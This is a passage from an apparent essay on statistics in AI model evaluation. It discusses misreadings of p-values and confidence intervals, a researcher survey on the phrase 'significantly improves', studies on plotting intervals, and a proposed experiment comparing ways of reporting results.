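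This mistake, like the one in the Canadian guidance, treats a measure of uncertainty as a forecast of the next result. To see how far each mistake can mislead in the small benchmark example, suppose an evaluator repeats the comparison of A and B on 1,000 new questions. The table compares the mistaken forecasts with the probabilities under two of the priors used earlier. One is the flat prior, and the other is the normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which suits the case where A is B with a small adjustment.

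| Result of the repeat | Mistaken forecast | Flat prior | Prior for a small adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads again | 96% (from the p-value of 0.038) | 93% | 58% |
| A's lead is within the first 95% interval | 95% | 83% | 54% |

Reporting an interval instead of a p-value would not help someone who reads both this way, because under either prior their forecast from the interval is at least as far off as their forecast from the p-value.

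### What "significantly improves" suggests

The survey's third question asked what readers should expect when a paper's abstract says that one system "significantly improves" over another. About 82% expected a hypothesis test, 57% expected a notable gain in performance, and about 35% expected the researchers to have tested practical significance. Respondents could choose several answers, and many expected both a test and a notable gain.

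This supports the complaint that "significant" sounds like "large". Whether the word misleads readers depends on the size of the benchmark. On the small benchmark, a gap must be at least 2.8 points to be significant, so readers who expect a notable gain will usually be right. On the large one, 0.3 points is enough, so the same readers would overestimate the gain.

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues recommend writing "statistical significance" or "practical significance" to make the meaning clear. Evaluators could do this and still use the test. Stating the size of the gap between the models in the same sentence would help more.

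The survey's percentages are uncertain because only about 12% of those invited took part. If the 57% who expected a notable gain were 31 of the 55 respondents, chance error alone would put the share among similar researchers between about 44% and 69%. The 395 or so people who did not reply add more uncertainty. If none of them expected a notable gain, the share among all those invited would be 7%, and if all of them did, it would be 95%. People who care about statistics may have been more willing to answer, so the field's understanding could be worse than the survey suggests, but we can't tell from the replies alone.

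### Are the alternatives easier to understand?

The survey did not ask anyone to interpret a confidence interval or a posterior probability. About 95% of respondents said they knew the definition of a confidence interval, but their confidence about p-values was a poor guide to how well they understood them. The results therefore show a problem with p-values, but not that another method would avoid it.

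Sadeqi Azer and colleagues rank the methods by how easy they are to interpret, with posterior intervals first, Bayes factors second, p-values third and confidence intervals last. This ranking gives little support to people who want to replace tests with confidence intervals. As evidence that confidence intervals are hard to interpret, they cite *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014), which found that people widely misread these too. That finding undermines the assumption that intervals are self-explanatory, but it doesn't establish that they are harder to interpret than p-values. A fair comparison would have to test similar readers on equally difficult questions about each.

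Ranking posterior intervals first is a judgement that the survey doesn't test, and respondents were less familiar with these intervals than with any other method. A reasonable argument for the ranking is that people often misread a confidence interval as a probability, and that reading is correct for a posterior interval, given the prior. But readers may overlook the prior, and specialists can also make mistakes, as Luettgau and colleagues do when they check posterior intervals for overlap.

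*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* summarises *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, a 2014 study in which Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher tested different ways of drawing intervals. When a bar chart has error bars, readers think values inside the coloured bar are more likely than values above it, and they treat the end of the error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. People in the experiments drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which a solid band covers the 95% interval and fades out beyond it. Violin plots, which are wider where values are more plausible, worked equally well.

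These results are good evidence for changing the charts, but not for choosing intervals over p-values, because the experiments compared different ways of drawing the same kind of information. Arawjo's "smudge plot" also differs from the design that Correll and Gleicher tested, in which the fading is derived from a statistical distribution. Arawjo instead sets the opacity at 20% at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval, and wonders whether starting the fade at the 90% interval would make readers less cautious when they compare two models. With any of these designs, evaluators would do better to plot the difference between two models than to plot each model separately.

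A direct test of the critics' claim would randomly assign readers to see the same comparison as a p-value, an interval on the difference, or a set of posterior probabilities, and then ask them to make a decision. The test could use the small and large benchmarks, which share a p-value but call for different decisions from a reader with a 1-point margin. Another group should see the p-value together with the observed difference and the number of questions, because otherwise the experiment would only confirm that people decide better when they know how large the difference is.
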